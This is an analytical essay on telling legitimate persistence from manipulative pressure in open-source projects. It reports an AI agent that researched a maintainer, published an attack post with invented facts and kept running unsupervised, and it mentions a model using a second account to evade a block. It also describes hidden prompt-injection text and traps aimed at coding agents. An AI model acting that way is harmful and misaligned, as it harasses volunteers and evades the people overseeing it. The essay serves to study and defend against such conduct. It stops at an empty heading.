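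The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication. One denial reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The operator didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the post.

An operator who had ordered the attack would have a reason to deny it, and Shambaugh had no private logs to check the account against. The agent also wrote that its operator had corrected it only after the incident. But it claimed to have deployed itself too, and Shambaugh didn't put much weight on the comment. Even if the operator's account is entirely true, the operator had set the agent up to answer people without anyone checking what it wrote.

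The operator also shared the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, a page of plain English that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to be an asshole, along with the line "Don't stand down". Nothing in it called for attacks on maintainers.

The agent published nearly the same text, but the operator could also post to the agent's blog, so the match proves little. It is also unclear who wrote each line of the file, because the agent could edit it and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" suggest that a person wrote some of it. Shambaugh had asked for a dated history of the file, which could show when each line was added, but the operator shared only one version.

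Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations:

- **75%:** the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction, review or approval.
- **20%:** the operator told the agent to attack him, or saw the attack coming and approved it.
- **5%:** a person wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot to write it, and pretended to be an agent.

He cites the speed of the agent's research and writing, its invented facts and its later apology as evidence that it acted alone. The apology doesn't fit someone trolling for fun, and the original post stayed up afterward, which suggests that nobody was supervising. His evidence for an operator giving orders is the anonymity, the missing logs and the six-day wait. His evidence for a person pretending to be an agent is that no agent was known to have done this before, and that one early study attributed about 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social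 network for AI agents, to people posing as bots.

| Evidence | Was it an agent? | Who operated it? | Did the operator direct the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity | Strong evidence of automation | No evidence | No evidence |
| Speed and style of the posts | Suggests AI-written text | No evidence | No evidence |
| Operator's account | Supports an agent | Gives no name | A denial without logs |
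| Personality file | Supports an agent | A few hints from the spelling | Contains no order to attack, but an order could have come separately |
| Apology, with the post left up | Little evidence | No evidence | Weak evidence against |

The best evidence in the table distinguishes an agent from a person, so it supports the low odds of 5% for a person. It is much less useful for distinguishing an agent acting alone from one following orders, because both would work through the night and write in the same style. The split between 75% and 20% therefore depends mostly on the apology, the lack of supervision and how far one believes the operator. The person the agent attacked estimated these odds himself, though he explains them in unusual detail.

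Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters less than people suppose, because in either case somebody had an easy and nearly untraceable way to harass a stranger. Which scenario is true affects how much blame the operator deserves, but not how much pressure the post put on Shambaugh.

### What projects ask contributors to disclose

Maintainers would have an easier job if contributors said which AI tools they were using. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for rules on AI in GitHub's 2,000 most popular active projects and found them in 245, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it.

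Disclosure rules differ between projects and sometimes conflict. RustPython asks for an "Assisted-by" trailer and forbids "Co-authored-by", which coding agents commonly add. Apache Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By". Contributors to the Python library requests must remove any AI co-author tags and take full responsibility for every line. A contributor who used AI may therefore have left out the trailer to follow the project's rules.

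Most of the policies are also about code. Only 42.3% address AI in comments and other communication, but those that do are twice as likely to ban it as to permit it. Maintainers of the database DuckDB may hide comments they believe AI wrote. Some projects, including the code editor Zed and Bitcoin's main software, go further and ban agents that work without supervision.

A rule at Vitest, a testing tool, comes closer to establishing who is responsible. Maintainers label a fully automated pull request "maybe automated", and the pull request closes after three days unless a real person responds. The maintainers don't have to prove anything about the account, because a person who cares about the change can reply.

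In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish instructions that help agents work on a project, records that reveal an agent's involvement, and rules about what evidence and human confirmation a contribution needs before review. None of the 50 projects they audited had such rules for the whole project. They propose that each project set out its rules in a file called an Agent Governance Manifest. The contributor's agent would prepare the evidence the file requires and a person would confirm it, but the maintainer would still decide what to do with the contribution.

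In a trial, 15 reviewers correctly identified a contribution's risk level in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. The difference is large, but the trial was small and tested only review, not arguments after a refusal. A manifest could give a maintainer a named person to write to, but it would do nothing about an operator who ignores it.

### How often people and agents comply

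To measure compliance with disclosure rules, researchers would need to know who used AI without admitting it, but disclosure is how they are supposed to learn who used AI. Most of the available figures therefore measure something other than compliance.

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, studied eight mainstream scientific projects whose pull-request templates all ask about AI. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026 disclosed any AI use. Actual use was probably much higher, but nobody knows by how much. Individuals can also distort such figures, as in one project the researchers studied, where a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

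*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examined 14,300 commits found by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms. Only 29.5% explicitly credited the AI. The share was 80.5% for Claude and 9.0% for Copilot, a gap that may reflect the tools' default settings more than their users' honesty. The search couldn't find commits that hid AI use completely.

Raskin and colleagues found that contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. The rate may be higher among other pull requests, since maintainers already disliked these. Some of the contributors may also not have used AI.

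Other projects ask the agent directly, in text hidden inside an HTML comment. GitHub doesn't display the comment, but an agent that reads the page's raw text receives it. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. They found 345 cases of defensive text, meaning text meant to restrict agents, get them to identify themselves or trap them. Of the 313 cases from June to September 2026, about 32% were requests for agents to identify themselves and 4% were traps. Three projects accounted for 69% of the 313, so the practice isn't widespread. In the one pull request they examined from a project called Fleet, the agent gave its tool and model as asked, but a single case can't show how often agents comply.

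The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026), written by the maintainer of a popular list of tools for AI systems. The maintainer suspected that agents were sending many of the submissions, and added a note to the contribution guide promising automated agents a faster merge if they put three robot emojis in the pull request title. Within 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emojis. The maintainer thought another eight also came from agents, which would make the compliance rate 21 out of 29, or 72%. But the eight are a guess, and a person in a hurry could have added the emojis too.

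### Why provenance might count

One reason is that an agent's follow-ups take little effort, so they reveal little about demand. When a person takes the trouble to write four times about slash dates, the maintainer learns that the person really wants them, but a scheduled agent will send four messages as long as nobody changes its schedule.

An operator can also run many agents, which makes sockpuppets easier to create. But five agents working for five unconnected users could still be evidence of five people's needs.

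Shambaugh argues that a bad reputation needn't follow an agent, because an agent can be deleted, edited or copied. By contrast, when Ars Technica published invented quotes from him, the reporter apologised publicly and readers knew whom to blame. An operator can switch an agent off, although MJ Rathbun argued that an operator can do little to correct one beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be switched off, and the account became inactive. People can hold an operator accountable if they can reach them, so an unknown operator is a bigger problem than an openly declared agent.

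### Three objections

It seems right to judge rule violations the same way whether a person or an agent commits them, since an empty reminder takes five minutes of a maintainer's time either way. The requests project applies this standard to mass submissions, banning accounts for "bot-like behavior" whether or not they belong to a human. Provenance can still help explain what happened, because several accounts can each stay within the rules while their common operator breaks them.

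Another objection is that agents that disclose themselves are treated worse than those that don't. Glama's maintainer used the trap's emojis to put human contributions first, so the 21 submissions that followed the instructions went to the back, while the eight suspected agent submissions that ignored them stayed among the human ones. An operator who learns of this has a reason to tell the next agent not to identify itself. In Kraishan's data, commits that explicitly credited AI also drew 23% more questions, although the comments weren't hostile. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, tries to avoid the problem by promising no penalty for using AI tools. But it rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use, so an honest person who writes like a chatbot could still be rejected.

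That risk is the most serious objection. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, maintainers gave no reason beyond "looks AI to me", or similar, for 117 pull requests, and bots did the same for another 54. Maintainers cited the author's profile for 82 more. One bot's list of common reasons for flagging an author included a new GitHub account and an unusual number of forks in a day, both of which would also fit an eager beginner.

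Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may confuse AI-generated work with poor work by inexperienced people. They take some comfort from how few of the accused contributors protested. But some of those who did protest denied using AI, and a newcomer wrongly taken for a machine may leave without protesting. The study had no independent record of who had used AI, so nobody can calculate how many accusations were false. In the comments under Shambaugh's post about the operator, readers accused a commenter of being an AI agent, and someone objected that they had no proof.

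### How much weight to give it

Being an agent shouldn't count as evidence that an account is pressuring maintainers. An agent that proposes the slash format, receives a refusal and stops hasn't pressured anyone. A missing disclosure shouldn't count either, because the disclosure rules are contradictory and people often ignore them.

Provenance should change how a maintainer counts other signals. If the three accounts that asked about slash dates share an operator, their messages are repeated requests from one party, and their agreement adds no independent support. If each account has its own operator, the maintainer should count them separately, as they would count three people.

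These adjustments should be no larger than the evidence supports. If an operator publicly admits to running several accounts, that justifies adding the accounts' messages together. A similar writing style is weaker evidence because it may mean only that several people use the same product.

Often the maintainer can't find out whether a request came from a person or an agent, and doesn't need to. The maintainer can reply, "I've decided against this because 03/04 is ambiguous. Please don't ask again unless you have a way to resolve that." This is fair to a person and also gives an agent a clear instruction. If the requests continue, the maintainer can respond to the repetition without accusing anyone of being an agent.

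## Telling legitimate persistence and advocacy from manipulative pressure

The best argument against trying to detect pressure at all is that a maintainer who tells someone to stop asking may be wrong about the change. Projects sometimes reject good ideas, and persistence may be the only way to get them accepted. Nobody knows how many good changes projects lose because polite contributors give up early, since those contributors rarely leave evidence that they were right.

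Suppose the slash-date contributor discovers that every file gives its country in the first line, so the program could determine whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March. They report this, but the maintainer skims the message, mistakes it for another guess about ambiguous dates and repeats the refusal. The contributor explains again and gets the same reply. On the third attempt, they attach a file with the line highlighted, and the maintainer understands and merges the change. A tool that measures pressure by counting requests after a refusal would score the third message highest, even though it resolved the misunderstanding.

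In 2019, an LLVM contributor got through to an unresponsive reviewer by asking again. Getting a mistaken refusal reversed can be harder, especially on a project with one maintainer, where a contributor can only ask again or leave. A rule against asking again would do the most damage on those projects.

This is a good argument against treating persistence itself as the offence, but it doesn't show that all persistence is alike. The contributor's third message made the point easier to see, whereas Jigar Kumar, in his third complaint to Lasse Collin, only noted that another month had passed. Philosophers who write about manipulation have tried to describe this kind of difference.

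### What philosophers count as manipulation

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do something they weren't initially inclined to do. Ordinary persuasion does this too, so a theory of manipulation needs a further condition to separate the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theories add one of three: the influence bypasses the target's reason, tricks the target, or pressures the target without coercion.

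Few everyday tactics bypass reason as completely as people imagine subliminal advertising does, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as hidden influence that works on people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of". A sockpuppet fits this definition, but a month of reminders doesn't, because the maintainer knows what the contributor is doing. Nagging is the usual counterexample to the theory. Belohrad answers that manipulation requires hidden intentions. That excludes a contributor who openly wants a merge, but it covers the XZ campaign if Kumar and Ens were working for Jia Tan, because they sent public emails while hiding their purpose.

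Other philosophers think manipulation interferes with reasoning without bypassing it. Gorin describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". This description fits the month of reminders, because the sender would have sent them whether or not the change was good.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets people to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief, a bad reason or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. The emails to the OpenJS Foundation about unnamed vulnerabilities would qualify if the senders knew of none. So would making a volunteer feel guilty about a deadline they never agreed to. Honest but relentless reminders are harder to count as manipulation on this account, because nothing in them is false. They might still qualify because, as Cholbi observes, people whose resistance has worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered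 values.

The pressure account of manipulation best fits a civil campaign that wears someone down. Kligman and Culver think influence becomes manipulative when someone stops trying to convince another person in good faith and starts trying to engineer their agreement. Rudinow adds that the pressure has to target a supposed weakness. Dennis Ens's email to Collin, which brought up Collin's mental health, would meet that condition, while "Any news on this?" might not.

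In a more recent version, Noggle argues that pressure manipulates people by getting them to act against their own better judgement. The maintainer who merges the slash format while still believing it's a mistake is a good example. But the campaign can also work on a maintainer who makes no mistake, and calmly calculates that ten more years of upkeep would be better than dealing with this contributor for another ten weeks.

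The accounts agree more about persistent argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has the right to decide and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. Such persistence is excessive, but it doesn't seem to be manipulation. A contributor who sends a sound new argument every week could therefore be a nuisance without being manipulative, and a maintainer can ask for a break without accusing them of anything worse.

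Most philosophers who discuss manipulation think it is usually wrong but that a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong. If a maintainer is ignoring a dangerous security hole, wearing them down may be better than leaving users exposed, though a method without manipulation would be better still.

There is no agreed definition of manipulation, so Barnhill's practical suggestion seems sensible. She argues that, for many purposes, agreeing on one matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether that feature is a problem.

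### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies face a similar question when they decide how their models may influence people. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Anthropic published this version in January 2026 and uses it in training. Claude should change people's minds only through "legitimate epistemic actions", such as sharing evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. Manipulation influences people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

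These two passages could lead to different conclusions about a campaign that wears a maintainer down. A tenth "Any news?" doesn't obviously bypass the maintainer's reason, but it isn't evidence, a demonstration or an argument, so on a strict reading of the permitted methods, Claude shouldn't use it to try to change a decision.

Claude's honesty rules cover only what it asserts for itself, so they would apply to an agent posting its own comments. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should basically never deceive "anyone it's interacting with", which would include a maintainer. If a contributor asks Claude to draft a persuasive message and then posts it under their own name, Claude's principles about avoiding harm apply instead. Those principles generally set a higher standard for what Claude does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. An agent that insinuated something about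 a maintainer's motives unprompted would thus be further out of line than one whose operator had dictated the insinuation.

OpenAI's equivalent for its GPT models is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values underlying the version of 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which presumably include a project's rule about how long to wait before sending a reminder.

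OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent, but the operator and the maintainer want different things. Much of its guidance concerns the user. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version in which models were to avoid "steering users with an agenda". An agent that an operator sends to get a change merged has an agenda by design, but the maintainer isn't its user.

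In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found two changes that might matter here. Under the new version, GPT should not get round restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. If this covers restrictions that a project imposes, GPT couldn't ask a second agent to carry on after a maintainer had blocked the first. But OpenAI now lets users override the principle about controlling side effects. A maintainer's lost evenings are arguably a side effect of getting code merged, though this change may make little difference in practice.

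Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A case in which an agent courteously asks a volunteer for the fourth time would be a better example than most of them.

Both companies admit that their models fall short. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". For general-access models, the constitution plainly rules out what Claude Mythos 5 did with its second account, although that test ran without the usual cyber safeguards. A maintainer therefore can't infer much about an agent's conduct from which company trained it.

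### Five working criteria

The philosophical accounts and the companies' standards suggest five things to look for in a persistent contributor:

1. They offer new reasons.
2. Their claims are true.
3. They are open about who they are and what they stand to gain.
4. They use whatever appeal routes the project has.
5. They accept a final decision, or answer it with a fork.

New reasons separate persuasion from repetition. Making only true claims rules out trickery, and acting openly rules out hidden influence. A contributor who uses an appeal route and accepts the result limits how long a refusal can take up the maintainer's time. Askell and Carlsmith propose rather similar tests for whether someone is gaining power legitimately, asking whether the process is fair, whether anyone can hold the person to account and whether they act openly. They had coups and rigged elections in mind, so the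 comparison doesn't imply that the stakes in a pull request are as high.

**New reasons.** A contributor's old reason may be correct and still unanswered, and requiring a new one would then reward invention over accuracy. As with new test results, a reason should count only if it addresses the maintainer's stated objection. The maintainer therefore has to state the objection clearly enough for the contributor to address it.

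Knowing whether a claim is true isn't enough to identify manipulation, because people make honest mistakes and can also mislead with the truth. "Three companies have stopped using this program since you closed my pull request" may be accurate, but it is misleading if all three stopped because they went bankrupt. The maintainer often can't check such claims, but can see how someone responds to a correction. A person who drops a false claim as soon as someone disproves it has probably just made a mistake.

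**Openness.** A contributor may have a good reason to stay anonymous, such as a stalker or an employer who would object, but can still disclose an interest, for example by writing "I work for a company that sells a product built on this." A pseudonym does no harm here if each person uses only one. A more serious weakness of openness as a test is that it is easy to fake. Jia Tan used one name for more than two years, and nobody had any reason to ask whether other people were behind it.

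**Appeal routes.** Many small projects have no appeal route, and where one exists, the people running it may be the maintainer's friends. Contributors can also abuse an appeal route. In Rudinow's example, a man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him when the officer asks. A contributor could mislead a conduct team into overruling a maintainer who had seen through the story. So an appeal counts in a contributor's favour only if they present the facts fairly. Filing the same appeal with five bodies is another kind of follow-up.

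**Accepting a decision or forking.** A contributor who thinks the maintainer is wrong can fork the program, which means copying it, adding the feature they want, such as dates written with slashes, and looking after that version themselves. The licence allows this, and the maintainer is left alone. But a fork takes skill and years of work, so a user who can't program doesn't really have that choice. Treating decisions as final also favours whoever has the power to make them. Accepting a decision should therefore mean not raising the request again until something relevant changes, such as the arrival of a new maintainer who is willing to look after the feature. Threatening to fork, as in "I'll fork this and take your users with me unless you merge it", is pressure, even though the fork itself would be legitimate.

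A more general objection is that manipulation depends on intent, which nobody else can observe. The criteria avoid this problem by looking only at conduct, and some philosophers think manipulation needs less intent than people suppose. Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents work as an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this.

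Baron's view is useful for AI agents because an operator can be reckless whether or not the agent intends anything. For example, an operator might be reckless in telling an agent to get a change merged without telling it when to stop. Klenk similarly treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether their method gives the other person a reason.

Because the five criteria cover only conduct, someone anxious and clumsy may fail several of them without wanting to wear anybody down. Someone patient and dishonest may appear to meet them all, and most of Jia Tan's early messages would have done well. The criteria are more useful for deciding which behaviour to object to than for identifying bad people.

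### Three pairs of cases

In June, a security researcher writes privately to the maintainer of the date program to report that a specially made file can take over the computer of anyone who opens it. The researcher attaches one as proof and says they will publish the details on 1 September, whether or not a fix is ready. The same week, a contributor whose pull request the maintainer has closed writes: "I've noticed some worrying things in your code. I'd hate to have to go public, so I hope we can find a way forward on my change."

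Both messages make it harder for the maintainer to do nothing, and the researcher's deadline may well be the heavier burden. They differ in what would resolve the problem. Only a fix would protect users from the hole the researcher found. The contributor would apparently stop worrying if the maintainer merged an unrelated change, even though any real hole would remain. Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and the contributor is using the program's security that way. The contributor's message may even be a threat, depending on how one reads "have to go public", and a threat doesn't count as non-toxic pressure.

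The researcher is open to criticism too. Three months may be too short for a volunteer with a job and children, and publishing could hurt users who had no say. If the maintainer has a working fix and asks for ten more days to test it, a researcher who won't even discuss the request has started to justify the pressure more by the deadline than by the danger to users.

The second pair is harder. A blind user can't operate the program's settings page because its buttons have no labels for a screen reader to read aloud. The maintainer replied a year ago that there was no time to fix it. The user has asked again at each of the four releases since then, in nearly the same words. An agent asks the maintainer every three days to merge the slash format, which the maintainer has refused because of the upkeep.

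If the test of new reasons is applied mechanically, both the user and the agent fail it. But "no time" only postpones the user's request, so it makes sense for the user to ask again when the maintainer is planning the next release. The agent's request has already been answered on its merits. At five minutes per reply, the user's four requests in a year also take about twenty minutes to answer, while the agent's would take about ten hours.

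The user might also write, "Every release tells me again that I don't count." This is meant to make the maintainer feel guilty, and guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation. On the trickery account, though, whether the remark is manipulative depends on whether the guilt is appropriate. It is fair to feel bad about leaving buttons unusable for a year, so the remark may be an accurate appeal to emotion. The maintainer could reasonably feel less guilty if they had spent that year fixing crashes that affected everyone.

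The comparison depends on how the user and the agent pursue their requests, not on the user's disability or the fact that the agent is software. If the agent were working openly for a blind operator and asked about the buttons once per release, its requests would deserve the same response as the user's. If the maintainer had explained that the settings page would be removed in the spring, and the user still wrote about its buttons every three days, those messages would be relentless follow-ups.

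In the third pair, one case is a public petition for slash dates, signed by 200 people, which includes the maintainer's reason for refusing and identifies who organised it. In the other case, a contributor privately asks six colleagues to comment on the closed pull request as if they had come across it by chance.

The petition applies far more pressure than the six comments, but it is more legitimate because everyone can see where the support came from and one reply can answer all 200 people. The six comments are a small burden, but they work only because the maintainer doesn't know that one person arranged them. Measuring manipulation purely by the amount of pressure would wrongly rank the petition as more manipulative. The hidden-influence account ranks the two correctly, but it is the weakest account for nagging, so even a project that wanted to keep things simple would need more than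 one test.

Contributors can have innocent reasons for organising in private. Several may want to compare notes about a maintainer who has treated them badly before any of them complains in public. Askell and Carlsmith allow for this when they write that secrecy is "often (though not always)" a sign of an unfair process. The colleagues could also undo most of the harm by adding one sentence, such as "A colleague asked me to comment because our team needs this too." The way the contributor chose them would still conflict with Wikipedia's rule on canvassing, but the maintainer would no longer mistake them for six strangers.

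### Whether detection would silence criticism

Non-toxic pressure is by definition aimed at whoever has the right to decide, so software that detects only this kind of pressure will produce evidence against critics and none against the maintainers they criticise. Maintainers can also lock threads and block people, so a flag could make a maintainer who is tired of someone appear to have an impartial reason to act against them.

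The people most likely to be flagged may have the fewest other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation can tempt the vulnerable as a tool against the powerful. Greenspan notes that people often recommend it to women in societies where women can't pursue their ends openly, and Bowers suggests that manipulative behaviour by prisoners may be a low-key way of fighting back. A contributor with no vote, no access and no appeal is in a similar but much milder position. Someone who works for a sponsor of the project can phone the maintainer instead, and no detector will flag the call.

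Accusing someone of manipulation can also be a way of not listening to them. Skwire raised this worry about a book on manipulative marketing, suggesting that its authors called certain practices manipulative because they thought the resulting choices were irrational. A maintainer could dismiss the 200 signatures in the same way, by assuming that nobody would want slash dates unless someone had stirred them up. Outsiders could also mistakenly conclude that a maintainer who changed their mind after a long argument had given in to pressure, when a good argument had persuaded them.

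One reply is that flags can apply to both sides, since the five criteria work almost as well for a maintainer. Did the maintainer give a reason, and did later replies address what the contributor wrote? Were the maintainer's claims about the project's rules correct? Does the maintainer's employer sell a competing add-on? Did anyone tell the contributor where to appeal? If the maintainer set conditions for merging the change, did meeting them settle the matter, or did the maintainer add new ones?

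Software could help with some of these questions, for instance by listing every reason a maintainer has given for the same refusal. A growing list would be worth reviewing, but it wouldn't prove bad faith, just as matplotlib's second reason for refusing the agent's speedup didn't.

Checking maintainers' conduct would also protect good maintainers. A maintainer who gave a clear reason, answered the reply and named an appeal route could point to the thread if somebody accused them of gatekeeping.

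Even if the software flagged both sides by the same standard, they would still be unequal. A contributor can lose access to the project, while a maintainer who is flagged repeatedly usually keeps the job because nobody else wants it. The software might also flag the least communicative maintainers least often, since closing pull requests without comment leaves almost nothing to analyse. Requiring a full explanation for every refusal would fix that, but it would add to the workload that makes pressure effective. A short reason, given once, seems a fair minimum. On a project with one maintainer, that person would receive both kinds of flag and have to judge complaints about themselves.

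## False alarms and what to do with a flag

Even a detector that treats contributors and maintainers alike can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because most disputes contain no pressure.

### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a site has 10,000 threads, and 100 of them contain non-toxic pressure. A detector with 90% recall flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 threads, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, so precision is about 15%.

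If engineers cut false alarms to 0.5% of harmless threads without losing recall, precision rises to about 65%. To reach 95%, the detector could wrongly flag only about five of the 9,900 harmless threads. The table shows how much precision depends on how common pressure is, which nobody knows.

| Threads with pressure, out of 10,000 | Harmless threads wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
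|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The last row is there because researchers often test detectors on collections in which about half the cases are real. Imran and colleagues' better model for forecasting toxicity had a precision of 0.945 on a test set in which 159 of 366 threads turned toxic. Their results imply about eight false alarms among the 207 harmless threads, or 3.9%. If only one thread in 100 turned toxic, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%.

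A human reader can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose someone reads all 585 flagged threads, recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly agrees with a tenth of the false alarms. That leaves 81 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, a precision of 62%, so over a third of the people still under suspicion have done nothing wrong. At ten minutes per thread, the reading takes more than 97 hours. The improvement is smaller if the reader tends to make the same mistakes as the software, such as suspecting anyone who writes a lot.

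### What each mistake costs

A missed campaign can take up a volunteer's evenings, leave a project with years of unwanted upkeep or drive a maintainer to quit. In the worst case, as with XZ Utils, the project gives an attacker control. But a campaign involves repeated messages, so a detector that misses the third may catch the sixth. A maintainer who merges the slash-date format under pressure can also remove it later, though handing over control is much harder to undo.

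A wrongly accused newcomer may leave, and then nobody finds out that the accusation was false. Afroz and colleagues warn that the damage from turning newcomers away comes late, because people take time to become long-term contributors. A project can look healthy for years while it loses its future maintainers.

How likely a flag must be to be right before anyone acts on it depends on how much good the action does if the flag is right and how much harm it does if the flag is wrong. Suppose a private notice to the maintainer does 10 units of good if the flag is right and 1 unit of harm if it is wrong. The notice is worth sending if the chance that the flag is right is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a block also does 10 units of good but does 30 units of harm to an innocent person, the chance has to be above 75%. A flag from the first detector, which has a precision of 15%, is therefore enough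 for a notice, but even a flag from the better one, at 65%, is not enough for a block. These numbers are invented, but a block will nearly always need much stronger evidence than a notice.

### Matching the response to the evidence

| Evidence | Reasonable response | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One automatic flag | A private notice to the maintainer | A few minutes of the maintainer's time |
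| A flag and a pattern that the maintainer can see in the thread | A second maintainer reads the thread and replies | Some of a colleague's time, though the contributor gains a fresh reader |
| A reader confirms repeated requests after a clear refusal | A request to stop unless there is a new reason, then a lock | The contributor needs another way to send new evidence |
| Several people have reviewed strong evidence and heard the contributor's side | A block, temporary at first if possible | The project may lose a good contributor |

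The notice should contain facts the maintainer can check. In the dispute that ended with a merge on 15 March, it might have read, "You refused this on 9 March. Two messages since then ask for the same change without a new reason." This wording doesn't call anyone manipulative. Only the maintainers should see the notice, because if the software posted it in the thread, it would be a public accusation with a 15% chance of being right.

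Many maintainers seem willing to go further on less evidence. When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they would be likely to close submissions without review if they had obvious red flags, such as drastic rewrites. Only 34% said they would be likely to bring in more people to sort submissions, which takes much more effort. A closed pull request is easier to reverse than a block, but only if its author knows what to dispute. Raskin and colleagues found 439 pull requests that maintainers had marked or closed as AI slop without giving a reason, although two projects accounted for 339 of them.

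### Responses that don't depend on motive

Several useful responses work the same way whether the contributor is manipulative, clumsy or right. For example, a project can have two maintainers agree on any disputed refusal and post it in the project's name. A contributor then gains little by wearing down one of them, and it becomes less plausible to blame the refusal on one person's pride. A project with a single maintainer would need outside help to do this.

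The refusal can also include an appeal route, such as "If you think we've misread this, write to the other maintainers once, and their answer is final." Some bots already offer something similar. Raskin and colleagues quote one used by Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, that invites authors to resubmit if they think their pull request "was closed in error". Another, used by the browser extension Refined GitHub, asks people who have tested a change to add a screenshot or video. Both give an innocent person something to do, although resubmitting to the bot that rejected the work is a weak form of appeal.

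A waiting period is most useful before a project hands over control. Software updates already have a comparable rule. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project relies on, now waits until a release is at least three days old. The delay gives people time to notice a malicious release, and security updates skip it. A project could wait 60 days between announcing a new maintainer and giving them access. It could still merge an urgent fix during that time, because merging a fix doesn't require giving its author access.

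A 60-day wait would probably not have stopped Jia Tan, who spent more than two years on the XZ attack. But the rule would have let Lasse Collin answer "Why wait until 5.4.0 to change maintainer?" without referring to his health. It might have helped more with the JavaScript package "is", because even a day's delay would have given the maintainer time to check the attacker's story with npm.

Locking can be routine too. If a project locks every closed pull request after 14 days, a lock isn't a judgment of the last person to comment, and maintainers don't have to call a courteous thread "too heated" to lock it. But the rule would also shut out someone who finds the missing evidence on day 15, so the project also needs a way to appeal a lock.

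### GitHub's 2026 controls

GitHub added several controls in 2026 that limit what outsiders can send to a project. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced in February that maintainers could restrict pull requests to collaborators (people the project has added as members) or turn pull requests off entirely. Turning them off also hides existing pull requests, including any reasons maintainers gave in them for past refusals.

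On 17 June, GitHub (2026) added a cap on how many pull requests each person without write access can have open in a project at once. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Later that month, GitHub (2026) let projects stop outsiders from opening issues. In August, GitHub extended the cap, letting organisations apply one limit to all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

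The latest change came on 28 October. According to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026), maintainers can now automatically exempt accounts from the cap if they are above a chosen age or have a chosen number of merged pull requests in the project. Maintainers no longer have to keep a list by hand, but the cap now applies mainly to newcomers. Jia Tan's account would have passed a one-year age test.

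Chiang argues that such limits address the volume of contributions but not trust, because the malicious XZ releases came from an account that the project already trusted. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, told fellow maintainers of the mapping software GRASS that he had left the exemption list empty so that the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

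The caps do little about pressure inside a thread because they count open pull requests, not comments. A contributor can comment every day on one closed pull request, or resubmit the same change after each refusal, without reaching the cap. But an agent pressing 30 pull requests on one project from a single account would have to drop most of them, which would spare the maintainer many of the follow-ups.

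### What the controls have achieved so far

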